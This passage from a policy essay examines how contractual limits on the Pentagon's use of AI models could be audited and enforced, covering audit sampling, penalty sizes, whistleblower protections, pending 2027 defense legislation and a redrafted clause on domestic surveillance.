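Checking whether the Pentagon keeps a commitment requires examining how the military uses the model. Brundage et al. recommended outside auditors and audit trails, meaning records detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct what a system did. For a military model, the log would hold every request, its time, the user's unit and the source of any data. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that nobody can delete an entry without detection.

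An auditor can't read everything, but sampling works well against large programs. If a fraction f of all requests are forbidden and the auditor reads m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose a model handles a million requests a quarter and an auditor reads 3,000 of them at random. At five minutes per request, that would take one person about six weeks. If 1,000 of the million are forbidden, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one is forbidden, the chance of catching it is 0.3%. So an affordable audit could reveal a surveillance program but would almost certainly miss a single search like the one in Tulsa, unless the software flagged it.

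This assumes that the auditor recognizes a violation, and that analysts don't run forbidden searches on another model that keeps no log. The log is also dangerous, because a foreign spy would learn a great deal from a complete record of what the US military asks its AI.

Auditing of AI companies is still at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and others, proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited checks of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A red line on classified work would need assurance near the top of that scale. Both this proposal and the 2025 proposal for outside reviews of whether companies follow their safety frameworks mainly concern developers' own safety and security practices. Neither would give an auditor the right to inspect a military customer.

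The Pentagon's own reviews don't fill the gap. Basumallik and colleagues report that Congress has told the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, including their compliance with ethical principles, by January 2028. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, and a small intelligence unit could do a lot of surveillance with fewer users. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. An auditor would want these records, but the draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

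Staff may notice a breach that a sample misses. OpenAI has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military, and one of them might see the Tulsa search on a colleague's screen. Federal law protects employees of defense contractors who report lawbreaking or abuse of authority to an inspector general or to Congress, but a lawful search that breaks the contract may not count as either. The contract could close this gap by explicitly allowing staff to report breaches of the red lines and by forbidding the Pentagon and the supplier to retaliate, including by revoking a clearance.

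This would cost little and could give an inspector general direct evidence, but the public would learn only what the inspector general chose, or was allowed, to publish. The channel also depends on that official's independence, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Someone who cares only about money will keep a promise if

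p × F ≥ G

where p is the chance that somebody proves a breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the breach. The ceiling on each firm's 2025 contract, $200 million, is a convenient figure for what a supplier might gain by secretly abandoning a red line.

| Chance of proving the breach | Smallest penalty that deters it |
|---|---|
| 95% | $211 million |
| 50% | $400 million |
| 10% | $2 billion |
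| 1% | $20 billion |

A big AI firm could survive a $2 billion penalty, and it could commit to one in advance by placing the money with a trustee, who would give it away if an auditor found that the firm had knowingly allowed a forbidden use. Few companies would want to tie up that much money, and if a violation had only a 1% chance of being detected, the bond would have to be ten times larger to deter it.

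The Pentagon is much harder to penalize. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract penalty that far exceeds the likely loss, and officials can't legally promise money that Congress hasn't provided. If a court ordered the Pentagon to pay $20 billion, taxpayers would pay it, and the officer who ordered the search might not be affected. The sum would be less than 2% of the $1.15 trillion budget that the Senate committee approved in June.

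Congress could impose something more effective. The section titles in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the Senate's defense bill, show how Congress usually does this. Several sections would withhold money for a program until the Pentagon delivers a report, and one would limit travel funds for the defense secretary's office. These sums are tiny next to $20 billion, but losing them inconveniences decision-makers. Criminal law can also punish individuals, and FISA already makes officials criminally liable for some unauthorized surveillance.

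Raising the chance of detection is usually more practical than raising the penalty. With the audit described above, a program of 1,000 forbidden searches would require a penalty of about $211 million, provided the auditor could also prove what the sample revealed.

### Limits set by Congress

A law could serve several of these purposes at once. Its text would be public, it would apply to the Pentagon's work with every supplier, and the president couldn't loosen it by memo. Tillipman argues that rules on surveillance and lethal targeting belong with Congress and the courts, because contracts bind only their signatories and involve no public deliberation.

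The best chance of such a law in 2026 has been the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Several Democratic senators wrote proposals for it. In March, Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would explicitly prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses in advance and notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Her bill would also bar most fully autonomous weapons.

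The Senate Armed Services Committee mostly followed the Coons–Reed bill instead. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee's draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Coons–Reed text first forbids these uses without a warrant based on probable cause, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which would seem to cover bought records. But it then exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

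If no law forbids the Pentagon from analyzing location data it has bought, an official could argue that the analysis is in accordance with the law and therefore exempt from the ban. A court might reject this reading because the ban would then add almost nothing to existing law. Still, the senators' wording has much the same weakness as OpenAI's contract, and the Arms Control Association judged the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The limit may be vaguer because it needed bipartisan agreement.

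On weapons, the committee would write into law the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, the latter a phrase from Senator Mark Kelly's amendment. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that this would effectively override Trump's June order to update Directive 3000.09, insofar as any update removed humans from the kill chain. The looser House draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, which must include procedures for identifying the commander or operator responsible for each use of force. The Senate draft doesn't address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether they would survive.

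The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly and Slotkin voted against it, objecting to the size of the budget and to the war in Iran. Slotkin did so even though her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) credits her with winning the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use".

The bill then stalled in the Senate, where a motion to open debate on 14 July won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By 15 October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include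 strong limits. The two chambers also have to agree on a single text, so any of these provisions could change or disappear.

A separate Senate bill in October, from the Republican Jim Banks and Gillibrand, would also require more reporting, but mostly by companies to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains that it covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report thefts of model weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and worrying model behavior within seven days. Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still accurate. As Vincent describes it, the bill sets no limits on military use and requires no public disclosure. Congress could similarly require the Pentagon to certify every 90 days that it has kept to its suppliers' restrictions.

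Laws also become outdated quickly when a field changes this fast. Basumallik and colleagues suggest making detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. Expiry dates would also give opponents regular chances to let the rules lapse.

### Whether suppliers should set limits at all

Defenders of the Pentagon would say that much of this is misguided, because the elected government should decide how the military fights, and voters can't remove an executive such as Dario Amodei. A company that draws a sensible line this year might draw a foolish one next year, and if only two or three firms make the best models, their executives' preferences could become national policy. Congress has shown some sympathy for this concern. Toh reports that the 2026 defense act bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service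 and reserves decisions on targeting and launch for government personnel.

The objection is strong against a supplier that wants to approve or block operations as they happen, but much weaker against a restriction that the Pentagon accepts in a contract. The government's own officials decide whether to accept the terms, and they can refuse and buy elsewhere, as they did in February.

Congress is also part of the elected government. Toh argues that the 2026 act treats the governance of national security AI as a matter for legislation as well as executive discretion. When the Pentagon sets the limits on surveillance in secret negotiations with eight companies, legislators have no more say than they would if the companies dictated the terms. Anyone who wants elected officials to decide should therefore welcome a law and want voters to see what their government has agreed to. Publication, audits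 and protection for staff don't give suppliers power over military policy.

Until Congress acts, a supplier still has to decide what it is willing to sell. Its restrictions are a poor substitute for law, but that doesn't oblige it to sell its product for every lawful use.

### One clause rewritten

OpenAI's amended clause bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data, but leaves its key terms undefined. A version that an auditor could check might read as follows:

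> (1) The Department shall not use the system to search, combine or analyze records of the location, communications, browsing, purchases or associations of Americans, or of anyone in the United States, unless a court order covers that use. This applies however the Department obtained the records, including by purchase, and whether or not other law permits the use. (2) Subclause 1 does not apply to (a) traffic on the Department's own networks, when the purpose is to find intruders, or (b) an immediate threat to life, for at most 72 hours, if the user logs the reason before starting. (3) Subclause 1 forbids, for example, listing the phones that were near a street, scoring people for loyalty, and searching intercepted messages for a named American without a court order. These examples do not limit subclause 1. (4) If a request aimed at other people returns records that subclause 1 protects,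 the user shall seal them and log the event. (5) The system shall log every request that uses personal records, the source of those records, and the court order or exception that the user relies on. Each quarter, auditors from the Government Accountability Office shall review every use of an exception and 3,000 other requests chosen at random. They shall publish the number of requests reviewed and the number of breaches. (6) A unit that breaches subclause 1 shall lose access to the system until the auditors confirm that it has corrected the cause. (7) No other term of this agreement narrows this clause. A change to it takes effect 60 days after the parties publish the new text.

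The rewritten clause gives clearer answers in the disputed cases.

| Use | OpenAI's amended clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the phones near a street in Tulsa, from bought data | Lawyers could argue either way | Forbidden |
| Searching intercepted messages for one named American | Unclear, because FISA may permit it | Forbidden without a court order |
| A search for a foreign agent also returns Americans' messages | Depends on what was "intentional" | The user seals them and logs the event |
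| Looking for a hacker on an Army network | Probably permitted | Permitted |

The new clause leaves out the word "mass", as OpenAI's does, because the Pentagon could get around any numerical threshold by splitting one large search into many small ones. The clause is therefore broader than either firm's public red line and would block some harmless work. For instance, Army engineers couldn't use the model to study phone locations when planning evacuation routes a month before hurricane season.

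It can also fail, because the log depends on analysts reporting honestly where their data came from. Auditors could compare a sample of entries with the Pentagon's purchase records, but an analyst could still avoid the clause by moving the work to another supplier's model, unless that supplier had the same terms.

The Pentagon ended its talks with Anthropic over a demand narrower than paragraph 1, so a supplier acting alone is unlikely to get this clause. The requirements for logs, audits and notice might be easier to get, because a supplier could attach them to whatever restrictions the Pentagon has already accepted.
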